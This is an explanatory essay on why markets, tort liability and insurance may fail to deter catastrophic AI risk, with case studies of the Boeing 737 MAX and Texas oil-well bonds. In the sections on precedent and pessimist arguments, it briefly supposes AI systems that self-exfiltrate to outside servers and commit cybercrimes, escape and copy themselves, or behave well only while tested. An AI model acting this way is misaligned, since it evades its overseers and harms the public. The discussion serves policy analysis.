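# Why Market Feedback and Liability May Fail to Discipline Catastrophic AI Risk

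## How markets, courts and insurers are supposed to make companies careful

Companies that build aircraft, drill for oil or run chemical plants can hurt people who have no say in how carefully those companies work. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide on an activity and profit from it. Governments can address the problem directly with safety rules and inspectors. But much of the pressure on companies comes from customers who switch to competitors, investors who sell their shares, victims who sue and insurers who raise premiums.

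People who study AI disagree about whether this pressure will work on frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The worry is tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. Some people who expect an AI catastrophe think the usual pressures will fail because AI is unlike any earlier technology. This is a novelty claim, meaning an argument that holds only if AI differs in kind from earlier technologies. Other arguments for the same conclusion don't depend on AI being new and would apply equally to an oil company, so the history of oil companies can be evidence for or against them.

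### Three channels

Market feedback is the pressure that customers, investors, lenders, staff and insurers put on a company when they react to harm or signs of it. Suppose a power tool lacks a guard and people lose fingers. Buyers who hear about it pay less for the tool or choose another. Investors expect lower sales and sell their shares, lenders charge higher interest, and some engineers leave. These reactions can start with a rumour, long before a court is involved.

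How well markets make companies careful depends a good deal on who gets hurt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers already have a reason to pay for safety, and in the simplest economic models their willingness to pay gives companies much of the incentive to be careful that lawsuits would otherwise provide. People who live beside a leaking waste plant buy nothing from it, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes that markets discipline companies too little over catastrophes that hurt outsiders.

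Tort liability, the duty enforced by civil courts to pay for harm wrongfully caused to others, is meant to reach those cases. A lawsuit comes after the harm, but the threat of one can change a decision years earlier. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) stresses that the expectation of paying shapes a company's choices. Weil describes the central policy problem of frontier AI in textbook terms: developers create risks that other people bear, so the law should make the developers bear them.

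A company with liability insurance pays a regular premium, and the insurer pays the damages if a claim succeeds. On its own, this should make the company less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers are supposed to counteract it because they have their own interest in avoiding claims. They can charge careless clients more, leave part of each loss with the client, send inspectors, make cover conditional on safety practices, or refuse it. Some also pay for research. For example, car insurers in the United States jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash.

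A premium also turns a remote disaster into a yearly cost. This matters because managers tend to hold a post for only a few years and answer to investors each quarter, so a very rare accident will probably happen after they have left. People also tend to treat very small chances as zero, and Trout cites research that finds the same habit among managers. An insurer that has to set money aside for rare losses has less room to ignore them.

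### What the channels need

All of this depends on people being able to see the harm. In the models Trout reviews, the less customers can tell about a product's safety, the further the maker's care falls below the level best for society. Harm that shows up late has much the same effect. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the wave of lawsuits came decades later, when it was too late to prevent the exposure and some of the companies no longer existed.

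Someone must also be able to trace the harm to its cause. In an example from Weil, one company publishes a powerful model for anyone to use. Foreign rivals learn from it and catch up, which pressures a domestic competitor to rush, and the competitor's system then causes harm. The first company arguably contributed, but no court would plausibly make it pay.

Liability also requires a payer with enough money. A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little. Insurance increases what victims can collect, but coverage is limited. Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of it, and that all American property and casualty insurers together have around $1.1 trillion in spare capital. Some losses are uninsurable, meaning they are too large, too correlated or too hard to estimate for private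 insurers to cover. Governments often step in after disasters too large to insure, and a company that expects a rescue has even less reason to be careful.

A lawsuit also needs a living claimant and a working court. Most industries can assume both, but Weil notes that the worst AI accidents people have in mind might be so disruptive that the legal system would stop functioning.

Finally, these mechanisms depend on repetition. Customers learn which brands are dangerous, and engineers learn what to fix, by seeing products fail more than once. Insurers depend on repetition most, since they ordinarily set premiums from records of past losses. With few or no past losses, they have to model the causes of an accident instead, which costs more and is partly guesswork. Trout finds that insurers facing a new kind of catastrophic risk typically leave the market, at least until a government pushes them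 to return.

### Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages

Courts can use more than one rule to decide who pays for harm. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were. If a chemical tank bursts even though its owner took reasonable care, the neighbours recover all their losses under strict liability and nothing under negligence.

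Under negligence, a company that meets the accepted standard of care has no further reason to improve, whereas under strict liability it saves money by taking any measure that prevents more harm than it costs, including one nobody has yet invented. Weil thinks this difference is decisive for AI because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so the accepted standard may be a poor one. Courts applying strict liability also don't have to decide what reasonable care in training a model would have been. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, to whom Weil was replying, worry that strict liability would hold back innovation.

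Punitive damages are money a court awards on top of compensating the victim, to punish or deter. American courts have long reserved them for defendants who acted with malice or recklessness, and have been wary of awards many times larger than the compensation, so they are of limited use against a company that was merely unlucky or a little careless. Weil wants to loosen those limits so that courts could make AI companies pay for near misses.

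### A company with less to lose than it can destroy

The best-known account of the solvency problem is a short algebraic model in Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, also credits earlier work by Summers (1983) and Landes and Posner (1984), but most later writers start from Shavell's version.

Let x be the cost of the care a company takes and p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, though by less and less. An accident does harm H. Society would like the level of care that makes the total of precautions and expected harm as small as possible:

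x + p(x)H

The minimum comes where one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. (In symbols, 1 + p′(x)H = 0, where p′ is the rate at which the probability changes with care.)

Now suppose that the company is strictly liable, cares only about its expected costs, and has assets A. If a court awards more than A, the company hands over A and is finished. The rest of the award is a number on paper. So the company minimises

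x + p(x)min(H, A)

where min(H, A) means whichever of the two is smaller. When A is at least as large as H, the two expressions are the same and liability works as intended. When A is smaller, the company ignores all harm above A. It stops spending when one more dollar of care saves it a dollar, and at that point the same dollar would save society H/A dollars. Shavell's own illustration is an electric utility with $100 million that can build a nuclear plant able to do billions of dollars of damage. It may spend too little on safety, and it may build a plant that it should never have built.

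In a hypothetical case, an AI system has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. One safety measure would cost $1 billion and cut that chance to 0.5%. Adding a second would cost another $10 billion and cut it to 0.1%.

| Measure | Cost | Worth to society | Worth to a company with $100bn | Worth to a company with $1tn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the chance from 1% to 0.5% | $1bn | $50bn | $0.5bn | $5bn |
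| Cut the chance from 0.5% to 0.1% | $10bn | $40bn | $0.4bn | $4bn |

Both measures are clearly worthwhile for society. The company worth $100 billion refuses even the cheaper first measure, because halving a 1% chance of losing $100 billion is worth only half a billion dollars to its owners. The company worth $1 trillion accepts the first measure but refuses the second. As a rule of thumb, a company refuses any precaution whose benefit to society is less than H/A times its cost. H/A is 100 for the smaller company and 10 for the larger one, whose value is still well below the $10 trillion harm.

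A negligence rule reduces this problem because a company that meets the standard of care escapes liability altogether, instead of only making it less likely. If the first measure were the only one available and courts treated it as the standard, taking it would remove the entire 1% chance of losing the company. Any company worth more than $100 billion would then take it, compared with a threshold of $200 billion under strict liability. But victims would bear all of the remaining 0.5% chance of disaster, $50 billion in expectation, and the company would have no reason to count that loss when deciding whether to run the system at all.

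Shavell's ranking of the two rules is less solid than the basic result. It assumes that care is effort with a money value, so taking care does not reduce the assets a court could seize. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs cash, strict liability produces more care than negligence, which reverses the ranking. The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out that spending cash on care also gives the company a small subsidy. Victims could have claimed that money in a bankruptcy, so they effectively pay for part of the care. The subsidy hardly matters for rare disasters. In the invented case it comes to 0.5% of $1 billion, or $5 million.

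A should include a company's future profits as well as its buildings and bank balance, because owners who lose the company lose all of these. That is why the example uses what a company is worth. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose work Trout discusses, show that the prospect of losing future profits can make a company more or less careful. If lawsuits are the main threat to its survival, it may take even more care than society would want. If the main threat is running out of money, it takes less care than the simple model predicts, because every dollar spent on safety brings bankruptcy closer. A start-up that loses money every month looks more like the second case.

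Shavell explains why companies have little wish to insure against harm that exceeds their assets. Someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm would have to pay a premium for the full $100,000, and 70% of that premium would cover losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. In the model, someone who cares only about expected costs never buys such a policy, and a cautious person buys one only above a certain level of wealth.

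The law can require companies to carry liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this tends to improve care if insurers can observe how careful a client is and set premiums accordingly, but weakens it if they cannot. An insurer can easily check whether a utility has installed a safety valve, but has a much harder time judging how well the utility trains its operators. The value of compulsory AI insurance likewise depends on whether anyone outside a frontier AI company can judge how carefully it trained a model.

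Studies of environmental liability find strong evidence that companies respond to the limit bankruptcy puts on their liability, but Trout doubts that this limit is the main problem for the largest AI developers. Trout considers whether each company could absorb a liability of $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, several smaller start-ups could not, and it was unclear from 2025 figures whether OpenAI and Anthropic could. But $20 billion is roughly the most that commercial insurance covers. Losses in the catastrophe scenarios could be far larger, and none of these companies could pay for a loss of $10 trillion.

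### The case for trusting precedent

Earlier industries have become much safer despite all this. The most developed argument that AI can follow them is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, that its effects will spread over decades as organisations slowly adapt, and that familiar institutions will have time to respond. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor.

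They hold that market forces will often give companies enough reason to prevent accidents, and that safety regulation should fill the gaps. They expect businesses to keep AI systems under human control largely because poorly controlled systems would make too many costly mistakes. They see races to cut corners on safety as an old problem, and point to fire safety in American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation. In each case, companies raced because others bore the cost of poor safety, and the race ended once regulation put that cost back on the companies.

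Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is the self-driving car. Waymo deployed cautiously, had the best safety record and led the market. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety caused a good part of the commercial success. They may be right, but a handful of companies is a small sample, and in the clearest case, Cruise, a regulator with the power to revoke a licence mattered more than customers did. The example therefore supports the combination of markets and regulation much more strongly than it supports markets alone.

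They also describe how the pressure did not work on social media companies, whose revenue kept coming even though critics blame their recommendation systems for many harms and the companies arguably neglected safety. They suggest this is because a car crash has an obvious cause and hurts the carmaker's reputation at once, while researchers still argue about what social media feeds do to people. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

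The optimistic argument depends heavily on small failures coming first. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal, its owners shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusts such a system with a decision that matters. On this view, people give AI systems dangerous roles only after the systems have behaved well in harmless ones. A system might behave well only while it is being tested, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can look for and that better AI will help them detect.

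They acknowledge three exceptions. The rewards of winning could be so large that the usual cure for races fails. A company could be so big that its eventual bankruptcy is "little consolation", because "it might take down civilization with it". An AI agent run by an obscure company could escape and copy itself. They argue for decentralisation to address the problem of size, and they treat the risk of escape as speculative, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They also reject attempts to quantify the danger, because there is no useful set of similar past events to count.

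By late 2026 the argument had changed its emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they still think people and organisations will set the pace of change. They see institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform, and they call resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence. This position is more guarded than the claim that market forces will often be enough, because it makes the good outcome depend on reforms that have mostly not happened yet.

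### Why the pessimists are not reassured

The opposing view has several versions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that humanity cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster it does not survive. Narayanan and Kapoor cite him as a leading source of the view they reject. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI will spread slowly where safety is critical but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's effects.

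The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with part of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. He accepts that new technologies normally go through a chaotic and unsafe early period before regulation catches up, and that AI's effect on jobs has so far looked ordinary. But he considers the risk abnormal because AI models develop dangerous abilities that even their makers did not foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that resilience is a better answer than restricting what companies may release. They conceded that slow adoption does not protect against deliberate misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adapt.

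Between them, the people who doubt that markets, courts and insurers can handle catastrophic AI risk give seven reasons.

- Companies are racing. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites a long line of research in which externalities and competition together lead to greater risk-taking: whoever waits may see a competitor collect the gains. Trout describes frontier AI as an existential race for market share, which pulls research money away from safety.
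- Their pockets are too shallow. This is Shavell's problem, with a very large H.
- The losses would be correlated, striking many policyholders at once, so that pooling them gives an insurer little protection. Thousands of businesses may run on the same model and inherit the same fault on the same day.
- There is no loss record from which to work out a premium.
- AI systems can act on their own. Trout gives the example of a model, still in testing, that copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. No customer has bought it yet, and no user told it to do anything.
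- Small accidents may not predict large ones. A system could behave well until it had enough power to do serious harm. Weil, who is no pessimist about the courts, accepts that liability works badly if warning shots are unlikely, or if the measures that prevent small harms do little to prevent huge ones.
- The worst outcome is a one-shot loss, after which no one is left able to learn, sue or pay.

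### Replacing "AI" with "chemical plant"

We can test whether each of these reasons depends on something new about AI by replacing "AI" with "chemical plant" and seeing whether the argument still works. The argument that a company worth $100 billion has no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss above $100 billion also applies to a company that runs a chemical plant. The argument that a system may behave well under inspection because it has worked out that it is being inspected is specific to AI. A plant's managers might behave differently during an inspection, but the plant itself cannot recognize one.

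An argument that still holds after the substitution is, if anything, easier to trust, because chemical plants, oil wells and reactors have been around long enough to show whether companies behave as it predicts. People have also already tried remedies for the problem it describes. If an argument doesn't hold after the substitution, it may still be true of AI, but the evidence has to come from AI itself.

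Some writers would object to the whole exercise. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that AI policy has fallen into an "analogy trap" by treating AI as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure, when some advanced systems are no longer only instruments. This is a fair warning against copying the law of chemical plants into the law of AI. But the test only checks whether an argument relies on any of the ways AI is different, and a surprising number of arguments about AI do not.

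The test works better for differences of kind than for differences of size. A chemical company's insurer also worries about correlated losses if the same faulty valve is in a thousand plants, but those plants don't make up most of the economy. One-shot loss is an even harder case. No chemical plant could kill everyone who might sue its owner, so the argument about one-shot loss seems to fail the test. But its logic doesn't depend on software, and it would apply to any machine that could kill that many people.

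## The Boeing 737 MAX: how customers and investors punish a deadly product

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, even though aircraft makers should feel market feedback more strongly than most companies. The people who die in a crash are mostly passengers and crew, and they and their airlines can refuse to use a plane they think is dangerous. Crashes also make headlines worldwide, and shareholders can sell within minutes of hearing about one. In Boeing's case, pressure from a customer had helped push the company into the design.

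### The race with Airbus

In December 2010 Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, launched the A320neo, an existing plane with new engines that promised to burn up to 15% less fuel. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that he saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the 737 and that the right answer was probably a completely new plane. Boeing changed its mind under pressure from American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). That spring the head of American phoned Boeing's chief executive to warn him that the airline was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. In July American ordered 260 Airbus planes and promised to buy 100 re-engined 737s, which Boeing had not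 yet launched. Boeing announced the new model a month later, with commitments from five airlines for 496 planes.

Updating the 737 would cost about $3 billion, by one analyst's estimate, compared with $10 billion for a new plane. But the updated plane's engines were larger and positioned differently, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and a false reading could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing concealed the software's existence from pilots, and one of its main aims for the programme had been to avoid simulator training for them. When a Boeing test pilot faced an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, he took more than ten seconds to respond, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidelines, and called the result catastrophic.

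Democratic staff wrote the committee's report and blamed much of this on pressure to cut costs and keep to the schedule. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The orders that started the race are public, however, and they show how lopsided market feedback can be. Airlines reacted to the fuel consumption of Boeing's planes within months by ordering from Airbus. They could not react to a flaw in MCAS that they did not know about, and the first crash came seven years after American's order.

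The economist William Lazonick also blames investors. Between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares and $17.4 billion on dividends, and Lazonick thinks some of that money should have gone into testing and safety analysis. He may be right, but a shortage of money doesn't explain why MCAS relied on a single sensor, because the plane already had two.

Companies were rushing unsafe products to market long before the 737 MAX. *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior* (Bromiley and Marcus, 1989) describes how Ford got the Pinto, a small car with a dangerous fuel tank, to market in 38 months instead of the usual 43 because it expected large benefits from selling early. Racing is therefore an ordinary industrial problem, and the argument that competition will make AI companies careless does not assume that AI is a special case, even though AI companies may be racing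 for a bigger prize.

### What investors missed after the first crash

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots tried to keep the nose up.

Boeing's shares fell by about 12% over the next few weeks and then more than recovered. The prices below come from the House committee, except the 8 March price, which comes from Schaeffer's Research's *Boeing Stock Retreats from Call-Heavy Strike After 737 Crash* (2019).

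| Date | Share price | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2018 | $383 | Three weeks before the first crash |
| 1 March 2019 | $440 | Record high |
| 8 March 2019 | $422.54 | Last close before the second crash |
| 2 December 2019 | $355 | Almost nine months into the grounding |
| 1 May 2020 | $133 | After the pandemic hit air travel |

Someone who bought Boeing shares three weeks before the first crash and sold them just before the second made a profit of about 10%. These are raw prices, so they can't show exactly how much the crash lowered Boeing's share price. They also reflect everything else happening to the company, including rising orders and three large Pentagon contracts, which The Columbian listed among the reasons for optimism. But they show that investors did not see the crash as a serious threat to Boeing.

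That was a reasonable mistake. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016, so investors could easily blame the airline instead of Boeing. But in December 2018, staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The most alarming facts about the MAX were in internal files, where traders could not see them. Investors in a frontier AI company would be similarly uninformed if it did not disclose a frightening test result.

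### What the second crash cost

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Boeing's shares fell more than 13% at one point the next day but closed only 5.3% lower. They fell again on 12 March as the European Union and India suspended MAX flights. Jasper and Johnsson (2019) reported that the two-day drop was the biggest in almost a decade. RepRisk's *Boeing* (2019), a case study by a company that sells risk data, puts the loss in market value at nearly $25 billion.

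The FAA grounded the plane on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted, and it was still grounded 18 months later. Boeing fired its chief executive and planned to connect MCAS to both sensors and stop it from activating repeatedly. In January 2020 it recommended the simulator training it had worked hard to avoid. Investors stayed relatively calm. Fortune (2020) noted that month that the shares were only 25% below their record and 10% above their level in December 2018. The pandemic caused most of the later collapse in the share price.

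It is hard to say how much of the pressure on Boeing came from the market. One customer, Ethiopian Airlines, immediately stopped flying its own MAX 8s, but governments grounded everyone else's, including those of airlines that might have kept flying them. Investors were reacting partly to the crash and partly to the regulatory action they expected. As with Cruise's self-driving cars, the harshest penalty came from officials who could take the product out of service.

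The criminal case cost Boeing much less. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS, and agreed the same day to defer the prosecution. In May 2024 it told the court that Boeing had broken that agreement by failing to set up a proper compliance programme. A year later it agreed to drop the case in return for $1.1 billion in fines and further reforms, according to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The trial judge, Reed O'Connor, said he had no authority to reject the deal, although he thought it "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The appeals court ruled against the victims' families in March 2026 and refused in May to rehear the case, according to *5th Circ. Won't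 Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026).

The fine is less than a twentieth of the market value Boeing lost after the second crash. The two figures shouldn't be added, because investors who sold in March 2019 were already allowing for fines and lawsuits.

Boeing settled most of the families' civil claims out of court, but some were still going to trial in 2026. In August, Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband Mick died on flight 302, heard Boeing accept full responsibility for the crash in a public courtroom for the first time (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). The same month, a federal jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the flight (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

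### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in mid-air, leaving a hole the size of an emergency exit. Nobody died. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to be careful by then, but the plane still left its factory with a door plug that could come off. This was a manufacturing failure unrelated to MCAS, so it doesn't show that Boeing had learned nothing about software. Five years of pressure may also have prevented other accidents, though nobody can count them.

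Investors could at least tell Boeing apart from its competitors. Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025) studied eight incidents involving Boeing aircraft in the first half of 2024 and found that Boeing's shares fell while those of Airbus and the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer rose. Market feedback depends on this distinction, because a company has little reason to be safer than its rivals if investors punish them all alike. Kunkel and Beyer found a less precise reaction to the blowout itself, a loss of nearly 5% across 19 aviation companies. Their sample included airlines, which had to cancel flights whether or not they had done anything wrong.

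Shareholders have had less success in court. In July 2026 an appeals court ruled that investors who accused Boeing of overstating its commitment to safety before the blowout could not sue as a class (Reuters, *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout*, 2026). A Delaware court then dismissed a suit that sought to hold directors and officers responsible (Law360, *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*). Meanwhile the business had recovered. By May 2025 Boeing had doubled its deliveries from a year earlier and won more than 300 new orders in a single month (Fortune, 2025). The rally ended that June, when an Air India Dreamliner, another Boeing model, crashed.

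### What share prices do after a recall

Boeing is a single, unusually severe case. To find a pattern across many cases, event studies compare a share's return around bad news with its normal return and treat the difference as the effect of the news.

In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, the classic study of dangerous products, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) examined recalls of drugs and cars. They found that the recalling companies' shareholders lost more than the direct costs of the recall, such as repairs. Competitors' shareholders lost money too. For cars, Jarrell and Peltzman concluded that these losses were enough to deter companies from making hazardous products.

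Jarrell and Peltzman also had to account for investors anticipating recalls. Suppose a company is worth R without a recall and R − C with one, and investors already think the chance of a recall is p. Its market value will be R − pC. When the recall happens, that value falls to R − C, a drop of only (1 − p)C, because investors had already priced in the rest. Jarrell and Peltzman put p at 10%, since each carmaker had two or three major recalls a year, and found that the correction made little difference.

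The same reasoning applies to Boeing. If investors had taken the Lion Air crash as a sign that a grounding was likely, much of the fall in Boeing's share price would have come in the autumn of 2018, and the drop in March 2019 would have been smaller. The March drop was the largest two-day fall in almost a decade, which suggests that investors had priced in very little of the risk of a grounding.

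Bromiley and Marcus challenged the result for cars. They found 147 major recalls by American carmakers in four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983, and kept the 91 that the *Wall Street Journal* had not foreshadowed. For each recall, they compared the share's return with its average over 229 earlier trading days. Shares fell by 0.64% over the day before and the day of the announcement, but rose by 1.11% on the sixth and seventh days afterwards, which cancelled most of the effect. Bromiley and Marcus suggest that investors had overreacted at first, but admit that the rebound may be an anomaly, and a six-day delay before a correction does seem odd.

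Their other results don't depend on the rebound. When they split the recalls by period, the fall was statistically significant only in 1977–78, when regulators were enforcing the recall rules vigorously, and then only for Chrysler, which was heading towards bankruptcy, and Ford, which was in the middle of the Pinto scandal. In about 40% of cases the shares went up. On 64% of the announcement days the newspaper also carried other news about the same company, so a manager could easily learn nothing from the share price. One Ford financial officer noticed that the shares fell on the day of an acquittal in a Pinto trial and rose after the company announced a quarterly loss and a dividend cut.

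Later studies disagree about whether recalls lower share prices. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* covers 1,460 American recalls of many kinds from 1990 to 2014 and finds significant falls, along with short-term gains for competitors. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, a student thesis by Stephan on 201 car recalls from 1980 to 2016, finds no significant effect. Investors probably react to recalls on average, but their reaction to car recalls is small and unreliable.

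It also has to outweigh the profit from taking the risk. Bromiley and Marcus write the expected gain from selling a defective product as

G = I − P × C

where I is the extra income from selling it, P is the probability of a recall and C is what the recall would cost. They estimate the terms for 1.5 million cars like the Pinto, in 1981 dollars. Leaving the fuel tank alone saved $11 to $23 per car, or $16.5 million to $34.5 million in all, and selling early brought in another $12.4 million to $20.1 million of profit. Lawsuits cost $23.6 million to $33.6 million. Without a recall, the company therefore came out $5.3 million to $21 million ahead, even after paying its victims.

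A recall would cost between $33.8 million and $150.8 million. Selling the defective car stops being profitable once the probability of a recall exceeds the gain divided by this cost, which is about 4% on the assumptions least favourable to the company and 62% on the most favourable. A manager who wanted to ship the car could easily find a number in that range to justify it.

### What the pressure depended on

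The pressure on Boeing began with victims everyone could identify. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law on flight 302, testified to Congress. Naoise Connolly Ryan fought the criminal settlement through the appeals court. If a product had shortened the lives of a million strangers by a few weeks each, perhaps none of them would have known they had a claim.

Investigators could also trace both crashes to the same software and the same kind of sensor failure. Even so, most people weren't convinced that the plane was to blame until the second crash. A careless airline could have caused one crash, but that explanation was much harder to believe after two in such similar circumstances. Boeing's customers and investors could correct their mistake because thousands of flights continued after the first disaster, whereas a one-shot loss would leave them no chance to do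 so.

Airlines could also buy from another supplier, though switching was hard. Lion Air alone had ordered 201 MAX jets. Collings, Corbet and colleagues, in *The effects of negative reputational contagion on international airlines*, found links between Boeing's share price and those of airlines with large MAX orders. An airline with a large order may care more about getting the plane fixed than about punishing Boeing.

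Because Boeing survived, it could redesign MCAS and keep paying fines and damages for years. A smaller manufacturer might have been judgment-proof after the second crash.

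## Oil companies: liability for damage a firm cannot pay for

Most oil companies are far smaller than Boeing, but even a small one could contaminate a water supply. Around 2000, four out of five oil and gas producers in Texas had annual revenue below about $1.05 million, and the smallest fifth had less than $27,000.

When a well permanently stops producing, its operator has to plug it, usually with cement, because an open well can leak brine into groundwater and methane into the air. The operator must pay for this just as the well stops earning money. An operator with few other assets can let its licence lapse and abandon the well, which then becomes an orphan well, meaning that no solvent company is responsible for it. The United States has an estimated 2.1 million abandoned and unplugged wells, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a digest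 from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER).

Shavell's model predicts that companies this poor will take too little care. A change in Texas law made it possible to check.

### A bond for every driller

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened when Texas made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape their debts through bankruptcy. In June 2001 the state passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond, which until then only some had needed. A bond is usually a promise by a surety company to pay the state, up to a fixed sum, if the operator fails to clean up. The operator pays the surety a premium, and the surety can turn down operators it doesn't trust. An operator with up to 10 wells needs a bond of $25,000, one with 11 to 99 needs $50,000, and one with 100 or more needs $250,000, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *P-5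 Financial Assurance Instructions*. (Despite its name, the commission regulates oil and gas.)

The requirement began in March 2002, but each operator only had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. Renewal months depended on when a company had first registered, so nobody could pick a convenient date. In the summer of 2002, some small companies therefore needed a bond while similar ones did not yet, and all faced the same oil price. Boomhower checked that companies with different renewal months had similar output. Oil companies did not start leaving the industry in unusual numbers at that time in neighbouring Louisiana, which had no new bond rule.

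In Texas, the share of companies leaving rose by 5 to 7 percentage points in the year the rule took effect. The table shows exit rates for companies that were producing before 1997, with each year running from March to February.

| Size of company | 2001–02 | 2002–03 (bond rule takes effect) | 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
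| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

About 10% of the smallest companies had left in each of the three years before 2001, so some may have left early because they knew the rule was coming. The largest companies left at the same rate as before.

Small companies also produced about 5% less once they had to post a bond. Most of that production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. In the year the rule took effect, almost 13% of the best leases held by the smallest 60% of companies passed to another operator, compared with about 4% in neighbouring years. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks it may have been doing more harm than good.

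After the rule, the number of wells orphaned by companies leaving the industry fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%, and blowouts, in which oil or gas bursts out of a well uncontrolled, fell by 69%. Large drillers broke the water rules about as often as before, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). This fits the model, because companies that could already pay for their damage had little reason to change. Some of the improvement among small drillers came from those with the worst records leaving the industry, so the remaining drillers did not necessarily all become more careful.

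The blowout figure is the least certain. Half of the blowout records lacked the permit number needed to link them reliably to a company, so Boomhower had to compare statewide totals before and after the law passed. Blowouts fell by 51% relative to Louisiana. Something else could have changed in Texas at the same time, although the other oil and gas rules the state introduced in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural. The count of orphan wells also leaves out wells the state had plugged by 2014. This would distort the comparison only if the state had favoured plugging wells abandoned just before or just after the change, and Boomhower sees no reason to think it did.

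The bonds had these effects even though they were small. Boomhower estimates that plugging an orphan well cost Texas about $14,300 on average, so a $25,000 bond for ten wells wouldn't pay to plug even two. The bonds probably worked mainly through the sureties, which had the same reasons as insurers to screen out careless operators.

Bonds of that size are far smaller than the worst damage a well can do. Boomhower estimates the damage from contaminating one water source at about $4.3 million, based on a survey of what Texas households would pay to prevent it. That is at least 160 years of revenue for a company in the smallest fifth. The estimate is rough, but even a tenth of that sum would ruin such a company.

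### How a rich company can make itself poor

Large companies can be judgment-proof too. A large company can put a dangerous plant in a subsidiary, a legally separate company that it owns. If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent normally loses only its investment.

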